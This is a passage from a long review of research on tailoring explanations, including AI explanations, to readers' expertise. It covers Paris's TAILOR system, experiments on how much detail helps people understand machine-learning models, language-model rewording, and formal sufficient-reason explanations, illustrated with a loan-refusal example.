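Replacing jargon with easier words works only if the reader already understands the ideas behind the words. In the 1980s Cécile Paris, a computer scientist at Columbia University, built a program called TAILOR that wrote descriptions of devices and changed their content to suit the reader. Paris (1988) explains in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* that earlier programs had mostly given novices and experts different amounts of detail.

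Paris compared adult encyclopedias with junior ones, and a car manual for mechanics with one for beginners. Texts for knowledgeable readers mostly listed an object's parts and their properties, while texts for beginners mostly explained how the object works. For example, an adult encyclopedia described a telephone's transmitter by its rigidly clamped diaphragm and its chamber of carbon granules. A junior one explained how sound waves push the diaphragm inwards, which presses the carbon grains together, so that electricity passes more easily and a stronger current flows down the line.

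She argues that experts can work out the process from the parts, so spelling it out for them would be redundant. Novices can't, so a list of parts leaves them with no idea how the thing works. A text for novices may therefore need more about the process than one for experts.

TAILOR had a record of the devices a reader knew and of the basic concepts they understood, such as electricity. It used this record to choose between the two kinds of description:

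1. If the reader knew the device, or the general type it belonged to, TAILOR described its parts.
2. It did the same if the reader knew at least half of the parts that mattered to how the device worked.
3. Otherwise it traced the process.
4. It then made a similar choice for each part.

One sample reader understood electricity and loudspeakers but not microphones. For this reader, TAILOR first described the telephone's parts, calling the receiver "a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm". When it reached the transmitter, which is a microphone, it switched from describing parts to explaining the process, in which a voice makes the diaphragm vibrate and so varies the current.

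The lender's letters could differ in the same way. A loan officer who knows the formula can use "debt ratio: 50 percent" alone. Someone who has never heard of credit scoring also needs to know that the lender adds points for income and subtracts points for debt. The shorter version would explain very little to this person, even though they may know every word in it.

TAILOR did not infer what a reader knew, so someone had to enter that information. Paris concentrated on content and did not study the choice of words in depth. She also acknowledged that specifying exactly when each kind of description is better would take a thorough psychological study. Pattabhiraman (1994), reviewing Paris's book *User Modeling in Text Generation*, pointed out that TAILOR was supposed to check whether a process involved basic concepts the reader didn't know, but seemed to have no list of basic concepts to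 check against.

### Do novices and experts want different explanations?

Recent studies find differences between novices and experts, but they often measure opinions. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave ten novices and ten experts three kinds of chart that explain a machine-learning model. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher, while experts more often found them incomplete or short of detail. The overall difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). The researchers measured satisfaction, trust and whether people could complete tasks with the software, but gave no separate comprehension test. The novices may have been content because the charts suited them or because they couldn't see what was missing, and Cruz and Lombrozo's results make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

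*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that explains technical analyses of language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Eighteen computer science students used the tool and answered multiple-choice questions that tested their understanding. Novices got 95 percent right, students with some experience 98 percent, and experts 100 percent. These results are encouraging, but the scores are so close to the maximum that the questions may have been too easy to show differences between the groups.

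*Know Your Audience* (2024) found that the people least familiar with a topic gave simpler machine-written research summaries much higher scores than complex ones for ease of reading and understanding. There was no clear difference among the people most familiar with the topic.

### Can a language model put technical charts into plain words?

Language models can now reword an explanation for each reader at little cost. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that tested this on seven types of chart researchers use to explain AI models. One ranked the factors behind a credit-risk model, and another was a heatmap showing where a model had found a fault on a circuit board. The 128 participants saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explaining how to read it and what it meant in practice.

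The texts raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the model's prediction by 0.26, both on five-point scales. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who seldom used such tools gained most. Truss and colleagues did not test actual understanding, so they leave open whether the texts helped people understand or only gave them an illusion of understanding. They recommend comprehension checks for high-stakes uses.

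The circuit-board text gives some reason for caution. It correctly said that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly, not why. Yet people's sense that they understood "how the model works" rose more for this chart than for any other. The text also said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, because the researchers had told the model that wrote it to include such improvements where it could. That sentence could make someone trust the prediction more without helping them read the heatmap.

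*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 50 people without medical training understood summaries of health research. They first read three summaries by experts, then questioned a chatbot about three other studies and read summaries that a language model had tailored to their questions. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the tailored ones, which readers also rated more highly. This suggests that tailoring can produce real understanding, although the expert summaries always came first, and asking questions may have helped more than the new wording did.

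Across individuals, however, the ratings did not correlate with comprehension. Many people got perfect scores on the tailored summaries, which would make a correlation harder to detect. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which readers gave similar ratings to summaries written by people and by language models, but understood the human-written ones better.

Rewording can also make an explanation less precise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers favoured a model's simplified versions for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, though this again measures only perceived understanding. But some of the simplifications replaced exact terms, such as "NP-hard" (a precisely defined class of computing problems), with vaguer ones. Rewording also doesn't help where no everyday word exists, as with the 10 in the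 lender's network.

Language models do not always write plainly. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries of papers scored as harder to read than the original abstracts on seven standard readability formulas, while researchers' summaries scored as slightly easier. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many of the most advanced models use constructions that are grammatical but unusual in human writing and linked to difficulty in comprehension. A model could remove every technical term from a letter and still write sentences the applicant struggles to follow.

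### How to detect an unknown word

A lender that asks applicants whether they are satisfied with its letters will not learn that they don't know some of the words, and may even conclude that the jargon improves the letters. Asking whether the letters are comprehensible works better, because jargon usually lowered comprehensibility ratings in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. But the lender could still miss an empty explanation with some jargon added, the case in which jargon raised satisfaction most.

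The lender would learn more by asking the applicant a question she can answer only if she understood the letter, such as "What debt ratio would have been low enough?" She could answer "40 percent" after reading the adequate letter but not after reading the one about the feature vector, in which case both she and the lender would find out that she hadn't understood it.

The lender could find out which word caused the trouble by asking readers to highlight whatever they didn't understand, as learners did with a chatbot's replies in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025). This method misses words that readers misunderstand without realizing it. Someone who thinks "debt ratio" means total debt divided by income, when the lender means monthly payments divided by income, would not highlight it.

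Test questions can also use words that readers do not know. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two interactive tools that teach non-experts how language models work. The 61 participants rated their understanding almost equally with both tools (3.45 and 3.30 out of 5), but they answered 57 percent of the questions correctly with the first tool and 67 percent with the second. The study was too small to show whether this gap was real. About a quarter of the gap came from one question whose four possible answers all used the word "weights", which only the second tool had taught.

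Participants who rated themselves higher did tend to score higher in this study, so such ratings can have some value. But they gave these ratings just after taking the test, when they had had a chance to notice what they couldn't answer.

After describing an object, such as a microphone, TAILOR updated its record of what the reader knew without checking whether the reader had understood the description. A modern version could first ask a question about the microphone and update the record only if the reader answered correctly.

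## How much detail helps people, and when does it get in the way?

The lender could send its two-sentence letter, or add the applicant's three figures, the three weights and the repayment records behind them. Horacek expected very short and very long explanations both to fail, which suggests that the best length is in between. Several groups of researchers have looked for this length, but their results conflict on what it is and whether it exists.

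### A music recommender explained in full

Kulesza and colleagues expected a middle level of detail to work best. Their program recommended songs in two stages. It first took five artists a participant had named, found the 15 people with the most similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and collected other artists those people played. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of these artists' songs the participant would like.

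The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight of the songs with printed explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The explanations came in four versions that differed in soundness and completeness. More complete versions showed more of the 15 similar listeners, and the most complete ones added a flow chart of the whole process. The soundest versions showed some of the actual trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree that roughly imitated all 100, or just one test, such as how loud a song was.

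The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made about the program from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst |
| Low | High | Second-best average |

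Both groups with highly complete explanations found them more worth the effort than the other two groups found theirs. The researchers had instead expected the medium version to be the "sweet spot" and feared that the fullest version would overwhelm people.

Showing the actual trees had drawbacks. People who saw them looked at the flow chart only about half as often as people who saw a single test, and they voiced more than twice as many questions and doubts as everyone else. They coped when they had the flow chart and the other extra information, but without these they had some of the worst scores. The people who saw a single test, though, trusted their explanations least, and one of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness.

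Each version had only four or five readers, so one or two unusually quick people could have changed the ranking. The scoring may also favour completeness, since people who are told about more of a program can make more correct statements about it. The sessions lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked about the explanations after every song, so participants studied them more closely than most people would study a song recommendation at home.

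### Rules about what aliens eat

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested many more people on a much narrower task. They invented aliens with individual tastes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw facts about an alien's situation, a suggested meal, and rules such as "if it is sad, it wants vegetables and candy, or spices", and had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. In a parallel set of experiments, the aliens needed medicine instead of food.

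The researchers recruited 600 people and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. Some experiments varied the number of rules from two to ten. Others varied how often the same condition came up, or how many new concepts the rules introduced. For example, the rules might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and use only that word afterwards.

A year later, much the same team ran a second round, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They recruited another 900 people, kept 367 of them, and added two tasks. In one, people worked out which food the rules would recommend. In the other, they said whether a change in the alien's situation would change the verdict on a meal. The table gives the estimated extra seconds people needed for a correct answer, first for food and then for medicine.

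| Addition to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

The repetition figures for Lage and colleagues are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. New concepts were the most expensive addition in both rounds.

People answered between 8 and 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated the whole phrase for a concept than when they gave it a name, though both teams had expected names to save time. So an applicant would probably get through "the share of your income that goes on debt payments" faster than a definition of "commitment ratio" followed by the new term, even if the letter were longer. A loan officer who meets the term fifty times a day might save enough time to make up for learning it. These experiments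 can't show whether that happens, because every question involved a new alien with new rules.

Accuracy hardly changed, although in the first round it tended to fall slightly as the rules got longer. More detail might still lead to mistakes when people have less time. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had removed people who made mistakes during practice, so any difficulty would show up mainly as extra time.

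### Visible weights and unnoticed mistakes

The aliens' rules were always the right standard for judging a meal, but in real life the rules can be wrong, and people may need an explanation to help them notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula much like the lender's.

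The formula used either two facts about an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Participants either saw its weights or saw only its result. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and every version of the formula predicted the same prices, so differences between the groups came only from how the formula was presented.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. They could have calculated the answer exactly, but eight weights were apparently too much to work with. Their own price estimates were also the least accurate. The researchers had not planned these comparisons with the eight-weight group, but the second experiment showed the same pattern.

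The test for mistakes used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this unusual apartment far too high. People who saw the formula's weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't, even though the weight for bathrooms was a clue to what had gone wrong. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

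Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the formula's weights overloaded people with information. In their third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the weights corrected mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, visible weights did almost no harm to people who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

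Overload may not be the only reason, because half of the people who were shown weights saw only two. The weights may have drawn attention away from the apartment. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar effect with eye tracking. When software explained its recommendations for a shift plan, users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They valued the explanations, but these had no clear effect on how often they accepted a recommendation or how confident they were.

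The lender's clerks could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a 20-year-old applicant's file lists 15 years in her job. A clerk who sees the weights may check that 4 × 15 makes 60 points and not notice that she would have started work at age five.

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its length. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings with the help of AI. When they used the AI to review their work after scoring, explanations improved their median performance at finding individual disturbances by about 30 percent over AI help without explanations. The review took extra time, and most of them preferred to have help from the start. However, the researchers measured performance against the same standard they had used to train the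 AI, so people who followed the AI more closely would tend to score better.

### How many concepts can people check?

A visible formula with eight weights is small compared with many explanations of image classifiers. Some explain a result such as "kitchen" as a weighted sum of concepts the picture contains, such as a stove and a cabinet. Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), pointed out that methods at the time used between 112 and 1,197 concepts, and asked how many a person can handle.

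The researchers recruited 125 people online. Participants looked at ten photographs and ticked the concepts they could see in each one. For each of four kinds of scene, software added up the weights of the ticked concepts, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would have given the right answer. A fourth group saw ten example pictures of each kind of scene and had no concepts to tick.

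| Explanation | Median seconds per photograph | Concepts recognized | Right scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 | – | 60.0% |

The differences between the figures in the last column are small compared with how widely individual scores varied. People given 32 concepts spent four times as long on each photograph as people given examples, with little or no benefit. Some of that time was unavoidable because the task required a decision about every concept.

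The researchers then showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would get right, and asked which they preferred. Sixteen was the most popular choice, with 33 percent, and only 6 percent wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, based mainly on these preferences. Recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody did the ticking task with more than 32. The researchers note that an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

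### Do longer answers persuade people?

The length of a language model's explanation is easy to change. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a medium length worked best, the kind of result Kulesza and colleagues had looked for. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a critical thinking test, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct. The answers were 42 to 150 words long and gave step-by-step reasoning followed by a yes or no. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

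The researchers sorted the answers into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates of how often people judged correctly, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught a wrong answer | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Accepted a correct answer | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

The intervals are wide, and those in the top row overlap. The design is also a problem, because each question had an answer of only one length, so length varied only between questions. With seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, there are only two or three for each, and a single obvious error among the medium ones could produce the whole peak. Friedman and colleagues allowed for differences in question difficulty in their statistics, but this can't do much with so few questions. Even the best result, 54 percent, is about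 what people would get by tossing a coin. The 25 and 31 percent are more worrying, because they mean that people usually believed the wrong answer.

There is stronger evidence that longer explanations make people more confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared explanations of three lengths and found that people had more confidence in a model's answers when the explanations were longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), a study of a medical image classifier, similarly found that when the classifier was wrong, people tended to have more confidence in it the more it explained.

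Longer explanations can also change people's decisions. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles and then saw a language model's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation. They changed 20 percent of their decisions after a detailed explanation and 8 percent after a brief one. The classifications were partly a matter of opinion, so it is unclear whether these changes were improvements.

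Shortening explanations also has a drawback. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that helps doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased the doctors' trust but led them to rely on the software too much. Giving short explanations or none prevented this overreliance but lowered their trust.

### When does an explanation seem complete?

Longer explanations may appeal to people partly because they seem to leave less out. *How people detect incomplete explanations*, by Korman and Khemlani, starts from the observation that any explanation can go on forever, yet people treat some as finished. For example, if you sneeze on a walk, you may be satisfied to hear that being outside made you breathe in pollen, which made you sneeze, even though you could still ask why you were outside.

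Their theory is that people turn an explanation into a mental model, a simple picture of one way things could have happened. An explanation seems complete if everything fits into one picture. The sneezing example fits into one because each event leads to the next. "Being outside caused sneezing, and having a cold caused sneezing" needs two pictures, one for each cause, so it should seem less complete.

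Korman and Khemlani tested their theory in two experiments, each with about 50 people, who rated explanations of invented things from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Two-step chains scored 3.56 and 3.26, and pairs of separate causes scored 3.02 and 2.83. An explanation with only one cause and no intermediate step scored 2.71, although it fits into a single picture, so they had to treat such explanations as an exception to their theory.

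They also cite a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues, in which people rated everyday explanations lower the more gaps they saw in them. Zemla and colleagues then tested whether people prefer explanations with more causes. For each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, they took two explanations with different causes and made a third by joining them. People rated the combined version higher than the separate ones, usually even when it gave more causes than people had said a good answer should have.

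This result and the finding that separate causes look less complete than a causal chain can both be right, because Korman and Khemlani compared explanations with the same number of statements, while Zemla and colleagues added more causes.

Earlier experiments had found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. In those experiments, people typically had to work out which causes were present, and one cause was enough to guarantee the effect. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people like extra causes when these make the outcome seem inevitable. A second cause can't add to that if the first already guarantees the outcome. A refused loan applicant is told the reasons and doesn't have to work them out, so she might well prefer a letter with three reasons to a letter with one, whether or not the other two help her get a loan. All these experiments measured how good or complete an explanation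 seemed, and none tested what people had learned.

### Why the results differ

The researchers used "detail" or "complexity" to describe very different kinds of added information. Detail helped when it was about the task people had to do. The flow chart in the music experiment described the process that participants had to explain. The extra rules about the aliens gave people more to search through before they found the one they needed. The weights in the apartment experiments showed how the formula worked, but not whether an apartment was strange.

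By this standard, word count is a poor measure of how useful an explanation is. The sentence "An income of 35,000 would also have been enough" makes the lender's letter longer, but it tells the applicant about a second way to qualify. The three weights take up less space, but she would have to do the arithmetic herself to use them. The list of weights would be the better explanation for a programmer who suspects that one of them is wrong.

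The time available matters too. The music listeners had up to two hours to get used to a single program. People who judged the aliens' meals had to start again with every question, and each addition to the explanation took them seconds longer. A doctor between patients is more like the people judging meals, and may skip a long explanation.

The stakes were low in almost all of these experiments. The alien medicines were meant to feel riskier than the alien meals, but nobody's health depended on either, and the results followed the same trends. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people had very little interest in explanations of a system they could not directly control. An applicant who needs the money and can act on what she reads may have more patience with detail than people in an experiment, but none of these studies included someone in her position.

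A person's expertise is only a limited guide to how much detail to give them. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) advise matching the level of detail to the user's expertise. A survey of experiments, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. But the people who did so well with the fullest explanations of the music recommender were all novices.

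### Detail on demand

If the right amount of detail depends on the person and the task, a designer could let each recipient choose. Software designers call this progressive disclosure. The program first shows a short version, and the user can open further layers. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends it for explanations, partly because people tend to explain things to each other only when the situation calls for it. The lender could send its two-sentence letter with links to the applicant's three figures, the formula, and the data behind the weights.

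Many users seem to want a simple explanation first, with more detail available if they ask. A literature review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), concludes that most systems should give a basic explanation automatically and more information on request. The 2024 survey also describes a study in which people benefited from seeing simplified feedback first.

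People may not open the further layers. The music listeners could consult any of their sheets at any time. They used the one about the current song almost every time, but those who had the flow chart looked at it only about once per session. Yet half of the people who consulted the flow chart then described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest offering such overviews on demand, but given their results, most people might never open them.

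People don't always read what is already on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants in its experiment often did not read the AI's explanations in detail. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) looked at real-world searches and found that only 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. Sources are different from explanations, and some of these users may not have needed to check anything, but the figure suggests that very few people will open a layer of detail just because it is available.

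Offering more detail on request may also miss people who need it. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), participants answered test questions and could click a button to see what an AI would answer. Some said they clicked when they had no idea or were torn between two options, and several said they didn't click when they felt sure. Clicking only when unsure is a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't help someone who is sure and wrong. Similarly, an applicant who misreads her letter and sees no gap in it would have no reason to look further.

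A system could instead control automatically when an explanation appears. *Less or More* (2025) tested an adaptive display for recommendations on very small devices. People were less satisfied with the adaptive explanations than with plain text that was always visible, and they accepted fewer recommendations than when a structured explanation was always visible. But every kind of explanation made people slower to choose, so there is still a reason to hide some of them.

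The first layer should therefore include anything that recipients need but would not think to ask for. The applicant's three figures belong in the letter, because she has no reason to follow a link to data she assumes is correct. Anyone who wants to check the formula will know to look for the weights, so those can stay behind a link.

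## Can the right amount of detail be calculated?

A lender that writes thousands of letters needs a rule for how much detail to include in each one. Researchers have proposed calculating this from the number of facts that settle a decision, the effort of learning and applying a rule, or the information an explanation carries. A model from 2026 simulates people using an explanation.

### The facts that settle a decision

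Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets software accept or reject papers. An author asks why it rejected hers. The editor replies that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every such paper, whatever else is in it. These two facts are a sufficient reason. In general, a set of facts S about a case x is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

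> f(z) = f(x) for every possible case z that shares the facts in S

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) notes that "PI explanation" and "abductive explanation" are other names for the same idea. Researchers usually look for the smallest such set, because it leaves out everything that made no difference.

Suppose the invented lender's applicants have incomes from 20,000 to 60,000, debt ratios from 0 to 60 percent, and 0 to 10 years in their jobs. The refused applicant has an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 50 percent and five years in her job. With ten years in her job, she would have scored 50 and got the loan. She would have scored 80 with no debts, and 90 with an income of 60,000. Since a change in any one figure could have got her the loan, a sufficient reason has to include all three.

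Another applicant has an income of 20,000 and a debt ratio of 45 percent. Even ten years in his job would only bring his score to 35 points, so his income and debt are a sufficient reason by themselves. People close to the pass mark therefore tend to get the longest explanations.

### Accepting some exceptions

A less strict version allows exceptions. The facts in S only have to settle the decision with a chosen probability δ:

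> Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z shares the facts in S] ≥ δ

Suppose every value in the lender's three ranges is equally likely and the three figures are independent. The table gives the probability that the lender refuses a random applicant who shares the listed facts with her.

| Facts shared | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Years in job | 17% |
| Income | 33% |
| Debt ratio | 37.5% |
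| Income and years | 33% |
| Debt ratio and years | 37.5% |
| Income and debt ratio | 75% |
| All three | 100% |

Her income and debt leave her with 10 points, so she needs 30 from her job, which takes 7.5 years. The 75 percent is the share of the range from 0 to 10 years that lies below 7.5.

Allowing a few exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a formula with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. A "yes" to the first is worth 1,000 points, a "yes" to any other is worth one point, and the pass mark is 1,250. When all 1,000 answers are yes, a strict sufficient reason, which allows no exceptions, needs 251 facts. The first fact alone gives the same result with a probability above 99.9999 percent.

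Someone still has to choose the threshold δ, because the method only finds the shortest list for a given δ. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, leave this choice to the recipient. If the applicant asks for 70 percent, she gets her income and debt ratio, and if she asks for 80 percent, she gets all three figures.

The result also depends on what the lender assumes about other applicants. If the lender assumed that their time in the job ranged up to 20 years, her income and debt ratio would settle the decision with a probability of only 37.5 percent, even though neither she nor the formula had changed.

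### How hard are these sets to find?

Barceló and colleagues worked out how the number of steps a computer needs to answer such questions grows with the size of the model, when all inputs are yes-or-no facts. They call a type of model more interpretable if a computer can answer the questions about it more easily. In the table, "easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the "hard" problems, nobody knows a method that always stays within such a limit, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

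| Question | Weighted formula | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many cases with these facts does the model accept? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for decision trees, which people often regard as the easiest models to read. Anyone can follow one path through a tree, but the path may include tests that made no difference, and the smallest sufficient reason may not follow the path at all. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that what is easy for a computer is easy for a person.

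A computer can instead find a set of facts from which no single fact can be dropped. It starts with all the facts and checks them one at a time, removing each one if the rest still determine the decision. This is fast for decision trees, though the result may contain more facts than the smallest possible set.

This shortcut can fail when the threshold is below 100 percent, because adding a fact sometimes lowers the probability. For example, adding the applicant's five years in her job lowers it from 18 to 17 percent. Arenas and colleagues give a small tree where a list of three facts meets a threshold of 5/8, and so does an empty list, but any two of the three facts fall short. The shortcut would stop at three facts when none were needed. They prove that no fast method always works for trees, unless a tree's smallest sufficient reason turns out to be easy to find. Their experiments suggest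 that general-purpose logic software can handle practical cases.

Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast, nearly exact method for weighted formulas. It ranks the facts by how strongly each one pushed towards the actual decision, then adds them from the top until the probability is high enough. It estimates the probability from random cases, and by the standard bound they use, about 18,400 random applicants are enough to get within one percentage point with 95 percent certainty. They argue that a bank customer would hardly care whether a reason holds for 95 percent of applicants or for 94.9997 percent. Their proof assumes yes-or-no inputs with even odds, so it doesn't directly cover the lender's three figures.

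This calculation is much harder for neural networks. To show that a set of facts is sufficient, software has to prove that no values of the other inputs can change the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that earlier methods needed about one such proof per input. Its method starts with a simplified network, chosen so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. As the method gradually adds detail to this network, the reason gets shorter. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, discard irrelevant inputs without testing them in a particular order, and report shorter explanations and faster results than an earlier method on medium and large networks. But *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest reason is just as hard even when the other inputs may change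 only slightly.

The problem is easier for a model as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) take the average over all cases and prove that an extra fact never lowers it. In the lender's case, two random applicants have a 70 percent chance of getting the same decision. If they have spent equally long in their jobs, the chance rises to 72 percent on average, although the same fact lowered the figure for the refused applicant. Dropping facts one at a time therefore works again, even for neural networks, if the cases come from a fixed set of data. The problem remains hard for a single decision, and the easier calculation would tell the applicant which facts generally matter to the lender but not why she was refused.

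### Her own facts are not news to her

The lists in the lender example contain only the applicant's own figures, which she already knows. The most useful part of the lender's letter, that a debt ratio of 40 percent would have been enough, doesn't appear at any threshold.

The length of a list also depends on what counts as one fact. If the lender's files combined income and debt into a single "balance" of 10 points, the two facts that give 75 percent would become one. The list would be shorter but harder to understand, because she has never heard of this balance. For a network that classifies photographs, the inputs are pixels, so even the shortest sufficient list can be hard to understand.

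In the experiments about aliens' meals, extra lines slowed people down but hardly affected their accuracy. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite these experiments as support for the claim that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, which Bassan and colleagues treat as well established. The results are a reason to avoid needless facts, but they don't show that the shortest list is the best explanation.

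### Michie's test

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards for machine learning that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

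Muggleton and colleagues report the first demonstration of the ultra-strong standard. They disguised the rules for "grandparent" as rules about invented chemicals, and a program called Metagol learned the rules from examples. Of 22 students who tried to work them out from the same examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven test questions correctly before they saw Metagol's rules, and 5.24 afterwards. Another 21 students, who were shown the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. All the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in, so people without this training might have gained less.

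Another experiment tested whether shorter rules are easier to understand. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules using only "father" and "mother", but three with an extra term that means "parent". The 78 students did not generally do better with the shorter version. It seemed to help only with great-grandparents, when the rules used meaningless names and nobody had asked the students to name the relation first, and that effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

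Familiar names made the rules easier to understand. Students who correctly named the "grandparent" relation answered an average of 6.56 of seven questions correctly, compared with 5.04 for those who named it incorrectly. Recognizing the relation may have helped them answer, or students who were better at the questions may also have been better at naming it.

Muggleton and colleagues' definitions account for what the audience already knows, unlike sufficient reasons. A term is public for a group if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. Someone still has to find out which terms are public.

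### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) propose in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a machine's rules help people only if those rules fall within a "cognitive window" with two limits.

The limit on complexity concerns learning. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a set of rules by searching through possible ones, and that they can search only so many. If n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a group can take in, the limit is

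> mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic terms, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In their experiment m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation beyond a group's limit will do harm.

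The limit on effort covers the work of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues write out each step as a formula and count its symbols. A position in noughts and crosses counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single move counts as 34. They then compare the total with the count for solving the problem using only the basic rules of the game. If the explanation's total is the same or higher, they predict no benefit.

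They tested this with the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. The nine squares become territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rules used "pairs", where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. For example, the rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none.

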